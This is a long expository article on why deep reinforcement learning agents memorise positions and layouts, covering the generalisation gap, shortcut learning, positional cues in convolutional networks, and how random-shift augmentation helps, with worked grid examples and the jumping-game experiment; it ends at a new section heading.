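# How deep reinforcement learning agents memorise positions and layouts, and how random shifts and other data augmentation counter it

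## How an agent learns, and what it means to memorise a layout

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network does the learning. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games from the screen image, control simulated robots and find their way through mazes. Many of these agents score very well in the environment where they trained but fail when somebody moves an object, a wall or the starting point. One cause is memorisation, which means that the network has stored which action to take in particular training situations in a form that does not carry over to new ones. A common remedy is data augmentation, which trains the agent on altered copies of its own experience, such as copies with the whole screen image shifted by a random amount.

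### Observation, action, reward

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a screen image or a list of coordinates, and takes an action. The environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. Take a grid of two rows and five columns:

```
.  .  .  .  .
S  .  #  .  G
```

The agent starts at S and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal G, which ends the episode. If it tries to move into the wall (#) or off the grid, it stays where it is. The shortest routes take six moves, for example right, up, right, right, right, down.

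What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps after time $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the six-move route has a return of $0.9^5$, about 0.59, and an eight-move route only about 0.48, so dawdling costs something. A value function gives the return to expect from a state if the agent keeps to its policy. The action-value function $Q(s,a)$ gives the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. In the top right cell, "down" has a value of exactly 1, because it reaches the goal at once.

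Value-based learners estimate $Q$ and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. The best known is DQN (deep Q-network), which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2013 to play Atari games. It builds on Q-learning, which Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, explains step by step. When action $a$ in state $s$ brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the learner blends its old estimate with a fresh one:

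$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight given to the new estimate, and $a'$ ranges over the actions available in $s'$. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first time the agent steps down onto the goal, the value of that move rises to 0.5. The next time it moves right into the top right cell, the value of that move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Over many episodes, the reward raises the values of earlier and earlier moves, back to the start of the route.

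A program could keep these numbers in a table with one entry per cell and action. Such a table only memorises positions, so if the goal moves, its entries still lead to the old place. DQN instead uses a neural network, in which different states share the same weights. The network can therefore give an unseen state what Plaat calls "some (hopefully appropriate) value or class". Most of the difficulty is in making that value or class appropriate.

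DQN also keeps a replay buffer, which stores past transitions, often the latest million. Each transition records one step's state, action, reward and next state. DQN trains on transitions drawn at random from the buffer, because consecutive steps look almost alike and a network that trains on them in order can get stuck in one part of the game. Random sampling doesn't add variety of layout, however, because a buffer filled in one level contains only that level.

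Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable when it turned out well. A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) both train an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates values. The actor's update depends on how much better or worse an action did than the critic estimated. PPO adds a clipping rule that removes the incentive to change an action's probability very far in one round of updates. Both algorithms collect experience with the current policy and discard it after learning from it, so they don't need a long-lived replay buffer.

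### Levels and the generalisation gap

A level is one version of an environment, with its own layout of walls, objects, start and goal. Procgen, a suite of 16 games from OpenAI, generates each level from a whole number called the seed. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Procgen's standard protocol, in which an agent trains on 200 fixed levels and is then tested on the full range that the generator can produce. The test is zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no practice on the test levels. An older benchmark with levels from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games allowed a million steps of extra training at test time.

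The generalisation gap of a policy $\pi$ is its average return $R$ on the training levels minus its average return on unseen levels of the same kind:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{training levels}) - R(\pi, \text{test levels})$$

Suppose an agent gets one point for reaching the goal in each level, with no discount. Agent A reaches it on 190 of 200 training levels and 600 of 1,000 unseen ones, so it averages 0.95 and 0.60, a gap of 0.35. Agent B averages 0.65 and 0.58, a gap of 0.07. An agent that moves at random might average 0.05 on both, which would give it the smallest gap, 0, despite the lowest scores. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues advise researchers to look at the test score first and the gap second. They acknowledge that some people might prefer an agent like B, because its score in use will be closer to its training score. Test levels that are harder than the training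 levels would also produce a gap, even without any memorising.

An agent has overfitted when training raises its score on the training levels but lowers its score on unseen levels or fails to improve it. Overfitting is easy to produce. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a PPO agent trained for 30 million steps on a single level reached stable performance on that level but still performed poorly on all the others.

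### Testing on the training environment

For a long time, few researchers measured this gap. Classical reinforcement learning studied how an agent learns within one environment, and generalisation meant coping with new states of that same environment. Researchers judged agents by how fast and how high their scores rose during training. In 2019, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues still called it "customary to use the same environments for both training and testing" in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. That is a fair test for a controller that will only run where it learned, but it cannot reveal memorisation, because the gap is zero by definition when the training and test levels are identical. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the habit also kept researchers from using the standard remedies against overfitting, whose benefit isn't visible when agents are tested on their training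 levels.

An agent can score well in some Atari games by memory alone, because the emulator starts each game in the same state and the same actions always lead to the same outcome. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, exploited this with an algorithm named the Brute, which records everything it has tried and replays the best run so far, with an occasional random action in search of a better one. In *Asterix* it averaged 6,909 points against DQN's 3,501. It also outscored DQN in *Space Invaders*, but scored lower in the other three games of the comparison. The researchers then added sticky actions, which gave the emulator a 25 per cent chance at every step of repeating the previous action instead of the new one. The Brute's average in *Asterix* fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

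DQN was therefore not replaying a fixed list of actions. The result doesn't show what else it had stored, because sticky actions change a game's timing but not its layout. Cobbe and colleagues cite maze experiments by other researchers in which agents memorised specific levels, and sticky actions and random starting points often failed to prevent this. In Cobbe and colleagues' own game, however, random actions during training did help.

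### Four kinds of agent on one grid

Papers use "memorise" loosely. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) says that agents memorise trajectories, other papers say that they memorise levels, and *First return, then explore* (2020) mentions both fixed action sequences and stored pairs of state and action. These are different things on the small grid.

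A *sequence agent* stores the list right, up, right, right, right, down, and follows it whatever happens. A *position agent* stores one action for each cell, such as going up from the second cell of the bottom row. It uses its absolute position, measured from a fixed corner of the grid, and ignores the goal. A *layout agent* stores an action for each complete picture of walls, goal and agent together. A *shortcut agent* relies on a cue that predicts the right action during training but is not what makes the action right. For example, it might train on hundreds of grids with the walls in different places but the goal always in the bottom right corner, and learn to get round any wall and into that corner.

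Now the goal moves one cell to the left:

```
.  .  .  .  .
S  .  #  G  .
```

The correct moves are right, up, right, right, down. The sequence agent and the position agent pass directly above the goal and end in the empty corner, as does the shortcut agent if it takes its usual route along the top. The layout agent's behaviour is hard to predict, because the picture matches nothing it has stored but the network still produces an action. It may act as it would for the most similar stored picture and also walk to the corner, or it may push against the wall until time runs out. An agent that had learned where the goal lies relative to itself and the wall would turn downwards one column earlier.

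The direction of the move matters too. If the goal had moved up instead of left, the sequence agent would have run into it on its fifth step, and the tester would have counted a success. In one experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) accounted for such lucky successes by working out how often an agent that ignores a coin would hit it anyway.

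Several kinds of agent fail in the same way when the goal moves, so telling them apart takes other tests. One test replaces the agent's second move, "up", with another "right", which makes the agent bump into the wall. The sequence agent continues through its list, moving right three more times and then down, and finishes beside the wall. The position agent is still in a cell for which it has an action, so it goes up and reaches the goal one step late.

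| Agent | What decides its action | Goal one cell left | One move slips | New walls, goal in the usual corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Number of steps taken | Walks to the old corner | Gets stuck | Fails, barring luck |
| Position | Its own cell | Walks to the old corner | Recovers | Fails, barring luck |
| Layout | The complete picture | Unpredictable | Recovers | Unpredictable |
| Shortcut | The walls and the corner | Walks to the old corner | Recovers | Succeeds |
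| Relative position | Goal and walls as seen from the agent | Succeeds | Recovers | Succeeds |

Training on many levels also helps distinguish position memory from layout memory. If the correct action in a certain cell is "up" in one level and "right" in another, an agent that stores one action per cell cannot act correctly in both. A large enough network can still store both complete pictures. A high score on 200 varied training levels is therefore evidence against sequence and position memory, but provides very little evidence about layout memory.

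An agent that has memorised layouts fails on unseen levels from the same generator, but an agent that has learned a shortcut can still succeed on them. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) likewise distinguish overfitted rules, which fail on new data of the same kind, from shortcuts, which fail only when the kind of data changes. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to chance accuracy when the shapes switched places, because it had learned location instead of shape.

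Geirhos and colleagues add that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, would prevent it from taking this shortcut. But game-playing agents can still take it. DQN's network, for example, feeds its convolutional layers into a fully connected layer, which can weigh the same shape differently in different parts of the screen. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent from pixels in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they then put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. It navigated unfamiliar mazes competently, so it was not just replaying a list of actions.

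### Data augmentation, and why agents complicate it

Data augmentation makes new training examples by altering existing ones. In image recognition, a photograph of a cow still shows a cow after it is shifted by a few pixels, mirrored or slightly recoloured. A network trained to label every copy "cow" has less reason to rely on cues that differ between the copies. *rQdia* (2025) dates the general adoption of such techniques to AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012. Augmentation can mislead a network even in image recognition. For example, a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) warns of flips and rotations where orientation carries meaning, and of shifts that push the important part out of the frame.

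For an agent the answer to learn is an action, or the value of an action, and actions have directions. Mirror the grid from left to right, so that the start is on the right and the goal on the left. The recorded first move was "right". In the mirrored picture that move runs into the edge, and a learner that keeps the old action and the old reward trains on a falsehood. Raileanu and colleagues give flipping as their example of the problem. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition that an alteration $\tau$ of an observation $o$ must meet if the recorded action is to stand:

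$$Q(o,a) = Q(\tau(o),a), \quad V(o) = V(\tau(o)), \quad \pi(o) = \pi(\tau(o))$$

Here $V$ is the value of the observed state. The alteration must not change that value or which action to take. A researcher can pick alterations that meet this condition, or alter the action along with the picture, so that "right" becomes "left" in the mirrored grid.

Shifting is attractive because it often meets the condition with no adjustment. If the grid is drawn inside a larger frame and the whole drawing is moved one cell to the right, every correct action stays correct because the agent, wall and goal keep their relative positions. Shifting also works on coordinates. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a random coordinate shift, which adds the same random offset to the positions of all objects.

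Such shifts hinder the position agent, because the right action in the same absolute cell now differs between copies. They affect the layout agent much less. The goal is four columns to the right of the start in every copy, so a network can memorise that arrangement, choose the right actions in every shifted copy, and still fail when the goal alone moves one cell. The shortcut agent also still works if the grid's edges shift with everything else and the corner stays visible. Ma and colleagues argue more generally that alterations that don't change the right action help an agent learn more from the experience it has, but add too little variety to prepare it for changed environments.

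## Why reward on fixed levels cannot rule out memorisation

An agent's training score depends only on how it acts in the situations it meets during training. Two policies that act alike in those situations earn the same score, even if they would act differently elsewhere. An agent with a perfect score on a fixed set of levels may therefore have learned a rule that works everywhere, a table of which action to take at each position, or one of many other policies.

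### One score, many policies

Researchers often describe a game with many levels as a contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions and two functions: $T(s'|s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s,a)$, the reward for taking that action. In the contextual version, as Kirk and colleagues define it, each state is a pair $(x,c)$. The context $c$ determines the level and stays the same throughout an episode, while $x$ is whatever changes as the agent plays. In Procgen the context is the seed. With $n$ equally likely training contexts, the training score of a policy is

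$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{train}}} J_c(\pi)$$

where $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected return in level $c$. That return depends on the policy only through the states that the policy reaches in level $c$. Because the context never changes within an episode, no state of an unseen level enters the sum. If the agent's observation shows the layout, somebody could rewrite the policy for every unseen layout without changing the training score at all.

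Suppose an agent trains on the grid of two rows and five columns only with the goal in the bottom right corner, and the goal then moves one cell to the left. The agent can stand in eight cells of the new grid, so it faces eight images it has never seen, with four possible actions for each. There are therefore $4^8$, or 65,536, ways to complete the policy. All of them have the same perfect training score, but only 136 lead from the start to the goal.

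Training on more levels establishes the right action for more images, but every unseen level contains new ones. Kirk and colleagues think it is almost certainly impossible to guarantee anything about new levels from the contextual structure alone. For example, if a level generator randomly picks which of two identical doors hides the reward, no amount of training can teach the agent which door to open in a new level. Any guarantee therefore needs a further assumption about how the training levels relate to the test levels.

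A network's structure and training procedure make some of the 65,536 completions far more likely than others. The counting argument shows only that the reward does not determine which one the network learns.

### How a network comes to store positions

Networks that play from images usually start with convolutional layers. Each small filter in these layers produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that records how strongly the filter responded at each place in the image. Because the same filter is applied everywhere, when an object moves three cells to the right, the response to it moves with it. This property is called translation equivariance. It differs from translation invariance, where the output would not change at all.

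To choose an action from the feature maps, most agents, like DQN, first flatten them into one long list for a fully connected layer, in which every number has its own weight to every neuron. With $C$ feature maps of height $H$ and width $W$ feeding $d$ neurons, this layer needs $H \times W \times C \times d$ weights (Sokar and Castro, 2025, *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Impala-CNN, a 15-layer network common in recent work, turns an image of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 feature maps of 8 by 8, and connects the resulting 2,048 numbers to 256 neurons. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, calculate that this layer holds 83.76 per cent of the network's 626,256 parameters. Averaging each feature map into a single number first would leave one weight per map and neuron instead of 64.

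A toy network with a single output shows what separate weights for each place make possible. The agent stands in column $j$ of a five-column corridor, the goal is in column $m$, and the network should output the number of columns still to go, $m - j$. One filter detects the agent and another detects the goal. The fully connected layer has a weight $w_j$ for the agent being in column $j$ and a weight $v_m$ for the goal being in column $m$, so the output is

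$$q(j,m) = w_j + v_m$$

In training, the goal is always in column 5. One solution is a table of positions, with $w_j = 5 - j$ and all the $v$ weights set to 0. Another computes the distance from agent to goal, with $w_j = -j$ and $v_m = m$. Both output exactly $5 - j$ in every training picture. If the goal moves to column 4 and the agent is already there, the distance solution correctly outputs 0, but the table outputs 1 and sends the agent on to column 5.

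Nothing in ordinary training favours the distance solution. The weights $v_1$ to $v_4$ multiply a zero in every training picture, so the learning algorithm leaves them at their random starting values, or only shrinks them if it shrinks all weights a little at each step. The network's output for a moved goal then depends on weights that contain no information from training.

Removing the fully connected layer only partly solves the problem, because the network can also detect position from the edges of the image. When a filter three cells wide slides along a row, a cell in the middle passes under all three of its weights. The first cell passes under only one if the filter must stay within the row, or two if the row has an extra zero at each end (zero padding). A filter can therefore respond to an object everywhere except at one edge, so a lack of response shows that the object is at that edge.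 Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a network with just one filter, five pixels square, to tell whether an image patch was at the top left or the bottom right. It succeeded every time, even though its last step kept only the strongest response in the image and discarded its location.

Deeper networks carry this signal further into the image. On images with wide black borders, a medium-sized network called ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two locations when they were 128 pixels from the edge. No point in a standard 224 by 224 pixel photograph is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the signal could reach the whole image.

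Kayhan and van Gemert also trained networks to classify images by whether a red block was to the left of a green one or the other way round. In all 2,000 training images, pairs with red on the left were in the upper part of the picture and pairs with green on the left were in the lower part, so either the order of the blocks or their position in the picture gave the right answer. The researchers then tested each network on new images with the same arrangement and on copies with the upper and lower positions swapped. The networks differed only in how they handled the image edge.

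| Edge treatment | Accuracy, heights as in training | Accuracy, heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding, output the same size as the input | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wider zero padding, so that every cell passes under the whole filter | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Wrapping the image round to its opposite side | 73.7% | 73.7% |

The networks that could detect position relied on it almost entirely, rather than on the relation, and did better on the familiar arrangement. A researcher who tested only on that arrangement would have picked the network with no padding, which was wrong on nearly every swapped image. These networks learned from labelled images rather than reward, but the ambiguity is the same as in the corridor.

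Padding only partly explains how networks encode position. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) froze networks already trained to recognise objects and trained a small extra module to predict each pixel's horizontal position from their feature maps. With VGG16, the module's predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.742, which fell to 0.381 when the researchers removed the network's padding. Of the common kinds of padding, zero padding revealed the most about position. Kayhan and van Gemert found the opposite ranking, with the unpadded network depending most on position. The tasks probably explain the difference, because Islam and colleagues measured the position information in networks that had not been trained to predict position, while in the red and green task position gave the answer. Less padding may reduce the information a network picks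 up incidentally, but the network can still use the unpadded edge when position helps it solve the task. Even averaging the feature maps does not necessarily erase the information, since *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) found that it is encoded in which filters respond as well as in where they respond.

Even if a module can read position out of a network, the network may not use it. Trumpp and colleagues came closer to testing whether a game-playing agent uses position. In Procgen's *Bigfish*, where a fish eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, they moved all the fish together across a still background and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. The probabilities changed substantially with the standard Impala-CNN. Some of that change might be correct, though, because the edges of the screen did not move, and a fish next to an edge has fewer ways to escape.

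### When a shifted copy tells the truth

That reservation about the edges applies to augmentation as well. If the right action really does depend on absolute position, training on shifted copies teaches the agent something false. Write $gs$ for the state $s$ after a shift $g$. The shift is legitimate if, for every state and action,

$$T(gs'|gs,a) = T(s'|s,a) \quad \text{and} \quad r(gs,a) = r(s,a)$$

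The first condition requires each action to have the same effect after the shift as before, only displaced. The second requires it to earn the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Euclidean Data Augmentation for State-Based Continuous Control* (2024) and *Reflex* (2026) rely on similar conditions for rotations and reflections. These transformations need a more general version of the conditions, in which the action changes too, as it had to in the mirrored grid.

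From the two conditions it follows that the best action is the same in $s$ and $gs$. To see why, compute the optimal action values in rounds, starting from $Q_0 = 0$ everywhere. Suppose that after $k$ rounds $Q_k(gs,a) = Q_k(s,a)$, which is certainly true at the start. The next round gives

$$Q_{k+1}(gs,a) = r(gs,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(gs'|gs,a)\,\max_{a'} Q_k(gs',a')$$

The sum runs over shifted next states, which covers all of them because a shift only relabels the states. Each term on the right equals its unshifted version, the first two by the conditions and the last by the supposition. So $Q_{k+1}(gs,a) = Q_{k+1}(s,a)$, and the equality survives every round. There is then an optimal policy with

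$$\pi^*(gs) = \pi^*(s)$$

Where two actions are equally good, other optimal policies may choose differently in different places, but nothing is gained by doing so.

The learner can treat all shifted copies of a state as one. *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (2025) builds a smaller decision process in which each set of copies is a single state. On a 10 by 10 grid that wraps round at the edges, there are 10,000 ways to place an agent and a goal, including those where they share a cell, but only 100 relative positions. In tabular Q-learning, bounds on how much reward the learner forgoes typically grow with the number of state and action pairs, so merging the copies can shrink these bounds considerably.

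The conditions hold only in some environments, such as an open plane with a visible goal. There, moving right takes the agent one column to the right whether it starts in column 4 or column 104, and the agent gets the reward when it reaches the goal, wherever on the plane that happens.

A wall that doesn't shift with the agent and the goal can break the first condition. Suppose there is a wall at the right edge of column 5. An agent in column 4 that moves right arrives in column 5. If the agent and the goal are shifted one column to the right but the wall is not, the agent starts in column 5, and the wall blocks it when it moves right. The first condition requires it to arrive in column 6. If the wall shifts along with everything else, the condition holds again. In terms of the contextual process, the shift then changes the context as well as the agent's position, so it turns one level into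 another, and the shifted transition is correct for that new level. An augmentation that adds an offset to the objects' coordinates must therefore add it to the walls' coordinates too, or leave enough room that the walls make no difference.

A goal defined by its place on the map fails the second condition. Suppose a delivery robot earns its reward at coordinates (5, 1), and no marker shows the spot. If a copy shifts the robot from (5, 1) to (7, 1) and keeps the reward, the robot learns that it can deliver at (7, 1), where the real environment gives no reward. The agent should use absolute position here because it determines whether the action is right. Kayhan and van Gemert concede the same about photographs, where the sky tends to be at the top.

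Shifting an image is in one way safer than shifting the world, because the world stays the same and only its image moves. Ma and colleagues require an augmentation to preserve all of the underlying state while changing how it appears. Shifting the whole screen image meets this requirement if nothing relevant drops off the edge and position on the screen itself carries no information. If the shift also meets the conditions on $T$ and $r$, a shifted transition is a correct record of a step in the shifted state, and an algorithm can add it to a replay buffer.

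Given a legitimate shift, it is possible to say exactly what training on shifted copies does. Let $f(s)$ be the network's output and $y(s)$ the target, which is the same for all copies of $s$. Draw the shift $g$ at random and write $\bar f(s)$ for the average of $f(gs)$ over all the shifts. The average squared error then splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[(f(gs)-y(s))^2\big] = \big(\bar f(s)-y(s)\big)^2 + \text{Var}_g\big[f(gs)\big]$$

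The first part is the error of the averaged output. The second is the variance of the output across shifts, which penalises any dependence on position. The total can be zero only if the network gives the same output for every shifted copy.

Suppose we shift half the training pictures of the corridor one column to the right on a wider canvas. The distance solution still has no error, because $-(j+1) + (5+1)$ equals $5-j$. The table of positions outputs $5-j$ for the original and $4-j$ for the shifted copy, where both should be $5-j$. Its average output is off by a half, which adds 0.25 to its mean squared error, and its variance adds another 0.25. Before augmentation, neither solution had any error. The shifted copies also train $v_6$, a weight that had never been updated. In this simple network, the improvement also extends to some new distances between agent and goal, because the network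 can only add one weight for each object's column. A network with more layers can still behave like the layout agent.

The calculation covers only the shifts and the states that training supplies. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that augmentation generally does not guarantee an invariant network: the network may be invariant only approximately, or only on data like its training data. They analyse networks trained to copy a finished policy. For an idealised case, the average of infinitely many infinitely wide networks, a theorem by other researchers does give a guarantee. If training includes every transformation in a group $G$, the average is exactly invariant to all of them. If it includes only a smaller group $B$ within $G$, the output for an input $x$ changes by at most $\kappa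 C(x)$, where $C(x)$ does not depend on the transformation and

$$\kappa = \max_{g \in G}\, \min_{b \in B}\, \lVert \psi(g)-\psi(b) \rVert$$

Here $\psi(g)$ is the matrix that carries out $g$, so $\kappa$ measures how far the worst-placed transformation lies from the nearest one in training. Weltevrede and colleagues use a robot arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle round the goal. With four training positions, 90 degrees apart, the farthest possible position is 45 degrees from the nearest training position, and $\kappa$ is about 0.77. With eight training positions, it is about 0.39. The theorem doesn't directly cover small image shifts, because two in a row can exceed the permitted range, so they don't form a group. Coverage plausibly matters for them too, and an agent trained with shifts of four pixels has no guarantee of handling shifts of forty.

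### What shifted copies cannot supply

Even when the augmentation works perfectly, an agent facing a new arrangement of walls and goal may not have enough evidence to tell which move is right. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) that this lack of evidence turns the task into a different kind of problem.

Their argument uses the idea of a partially observed problem, in which the agent cannot see something that matters, as in a card game with hidden hands. A maze drawn in full on the screen hides nothing in the ordinary sense. But many possible worlds agree on all the training levels and disagree about new ones, and the agent does not know which of them it is in. Let $D$ be the training data and $P(M|D)$ the probability of each possible world $M$ given that data. The agent's expected test score is then

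$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M|D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

This is the score in an imaginary game where each episode takes place in a randomly chosen world and the agent doesn't know which one. Ghosh and colleagues call the game an epistemic POMDP (partially observed Markov decision process), "epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. A fully observed problem has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state. In a partially observed problem, the best policy may need to remember past events or try an action to learn something. A policy without memory may do best by randomising its actions.

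They demonstrated this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing from FashionMNIST and guesses which of ten classes it belongs to. It is penalised for each wrong guess and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right or has used up 20 steps. They trained DQN on 10,000 pictures, then compared it on new ones with two simple policies. One made its best guess first and then guessed at random, and the other ruled out each label that had already proved wrong. DQN did worse than both. It had learned to choose the label it rated most likely, which is the best policy when the label is certain, but on an unfamiliar picture it could repeat the same wrong answer until it ran out of steps.

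Suppose three agents each label 90 per cent of new pictures correctly on the first guess. Each wrong guess loses one point, and after a wrong first guess the other nine labels are equally likely. An agent that keeps repeating its first guess loses 20 points on one picture in ten, or 2.0 per picture on average. One that guesses at random after the first step loses about 0.88 on average, and one that eliminates the labels it has already tried loses 0.5.

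An agent that may not use memory does best by randomising its guesses. Let $p_i$ be the probability that label $i$ is correct and $q_i$ the probability that the agent guesses it at each step. With no time limit, the expected number of guesses is $\sum_i p_i/q_i$, which is smallest when $q_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. If a picture is a T-shirt with probability 0.9 and a coat with probability 0.1, the agent should guess "T-shirt" with probability 0.75 and "coat" with probability 0.25. It then needs 1.6 guesses on average, compared with 1.1 if it could use memory. An agent that always guesses "T-shirt" would never finish when the picture is a coat.

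*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), a blog post about the same work, describes the equivalent failure in a maze. The agent takes a wrong turn or runs into a wall, sees the same picture as before, and repeats the mistake. A policy that treated the bump as evidence would try another direction. An observer who sees only the low test score might attribute it to memorised layouts, when a single misjudged cell was enough to trap the agent.

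The argument needs several assumptions. The true world must be drawn from the distribution that the agent's prior beliefs describe, and the agent must get only one episode in the test level. Uncertainty must also affect the choice of action, because a fixed policy loses nothing if the same move is best in every plausible world. Finally, the agent must be able to try again after a wrong guess. If its first mistake drops it into lava, it can't find the right action by elimination, though it might still do well to take a safer route. Nobody can compute $P(M|D)$ for most interesting games, so the researchers built an approximation named LEEP, which trains on random resamples of the training levels. LEEP scored higher than PPO on unseen levels in four Procgen games. This supports the approach but doesn't show how much of the usual gap between training and test scores comes from uncertainty and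 how much from memorised positions.

Seen this way, augmentation with shifts is prior knowledge. With it, the learner discards every possible world in which moving everything together changes the right action. In the corridor, that is enough to rule out the table of positions. The remaining worlds can still differ in which action is right when a wall is in a new place. If absolute position does matter in the real environment, the learner has also discarded the true world.

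## The jumping game: an experiment where the right rule is known

In most games used to test agents, nobody can write down the best policy, so researchers can't tell from a bad score on new levels what the agent should have learned. *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization* (Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen, 2018) introduced a game simple enough that the best policy is known. The right action depends only on the distance between the agent and an obstacle, and shifting the whole picture doesn't change that distance.

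### One distance and 1,271 levels

The screen is a black square of 60 by 60 pixels, crossed by a white floor one pixel thick. The agent is a grey rectangle that starts at the far left of the floor, and the obstacle is a white rectangle further along. The agent has two actions, "right" and "jump". "Right" moves it one pixel. "Jump" sends it diagonally up to 15 pixels above the floor and diagonally back down, and its actions have no effect until it lands. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every pixel it moves to the right, even in the air. The episode ends when it reaches the right side of the screen or touches the obstacle.

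The researchers chose the sizes so that only one distance works, and the agent crashes if it jumps a pixel too early or too late. This makes lucky successes rare. In a level where the agent must move right 16 times and then jump, an agent choosing actions at random would succeed once in 131,072 attempts.

The levels, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues call tasks, differ in floor height and obstacle position. There are 1,271 of them, which matches 41 floor heights times 31 obstacle positions. The agent trains on 6 and is then tested on the other 1,265 without further training.

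### Two solutions with the same score

Write $a$ for the agent's horizontal position and $o$ for the obstacle's, both measured in pixels from the left of the screen. As an example, take the distance for a successful jump to be 14 pixels, the figure that Arnold and Sha (2023), in *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL*, give for their version of the game. One solution is to jump when

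$$o - a = 14$$

The other is to recognise the level from the obstacle's position and jump at a stored value of $a$. Suppose the training levels have obstacles at 20, 30 and 40.

| Obstacle at | Distance rule jumps at | Stored list jumps at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (training) | 6 | 6 | Both clear it |
| 30 (training) | 16 | 16 | Both clear it |
| 40 (training) | 26 | 26 | Both clear it |
| 27 (new) | 13 | 16, if it uses the nearest entry | Only the distance rule clears it |

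As in the corridor, both solutions earn the same training reward. In the new level, the second agent jumps when the obstacle is only 11 pixels away, and crashes.

A network might also fill the gaps in its list by drawing a straight line through the stored points. The line through (20, 6), (30, 16) and (40, 26) passes through the correct answer, (27, 13), so this network would be following the distance rule. Whether a network that memorises examples ends up following the rule therefore depends on how it fills the gaps between them.

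With ordinary training, the agent solved all 6 training levels but only 36 of the 1,265 unseen ones (2.8 per cent). The pattern was the same with A2C and double DQN, a variant of DQN designed to overestimate values less.

An agent that ignored the screen and always jumped at the same pixel would do about as well, because it would clear one obstacle position at all 41 floor heights. An agent that used a stored list like the one above but ignored the floor height would do better. The training levels included at least two obstacle positions, so it would solve at least 2 × 41 − 6 = 76 unseen levels. The real agent apparently tied its jumps to the floor height as well, so it is more like the layout agent on the small grid than an agent with a simple list of positions.

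### A random place on a larger screen

Tachet des Combes and colleagues then changed only the input, leaving the actions and rewards as they were. At the start of each episode they drew random horizontal and vertical offsets and pasted the 60 by 60 pixel game screen at that position in a black 80 by 80 pixel image. They kept the offsets fixed until the episode ended, so a step to the right still looked like a step of one pixel. The symmetry conditions above allow this shift because the agent, obstacle and floor all move together.

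The researchers varied the number of possible offsets in each direction from 1 to 21, giving 1 to 441 placements. At best, the agent solved 1,263 of the 1,265 unseen levels, or 99.8 per cent. An agent that always saw the game at the same place in the larger image performed exactly as it did on the original screen, so the black margin alone made no difference.

The shifts improve performance by showing the agent obstacle positions missing from the original training set, to which the network did not generalise by itself. With horizontal offsets of 0 to 20 pixels, the training obstacles at 20, 30 and 40 appear at every position from 20 to 60 on the larger screen. An obstacle at 27 is no longer new, because the agent has seen the obstacle at 20 shifted by 7 and has learned to jump at 13 in that picture.

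So a near-perfect test score also doesn't prove that the network subtracts one position from the other. A longer list with an entry for each of the 41 obstacle positions on the larger screen would produce the same jumps.

### Measuring from the end of the floor

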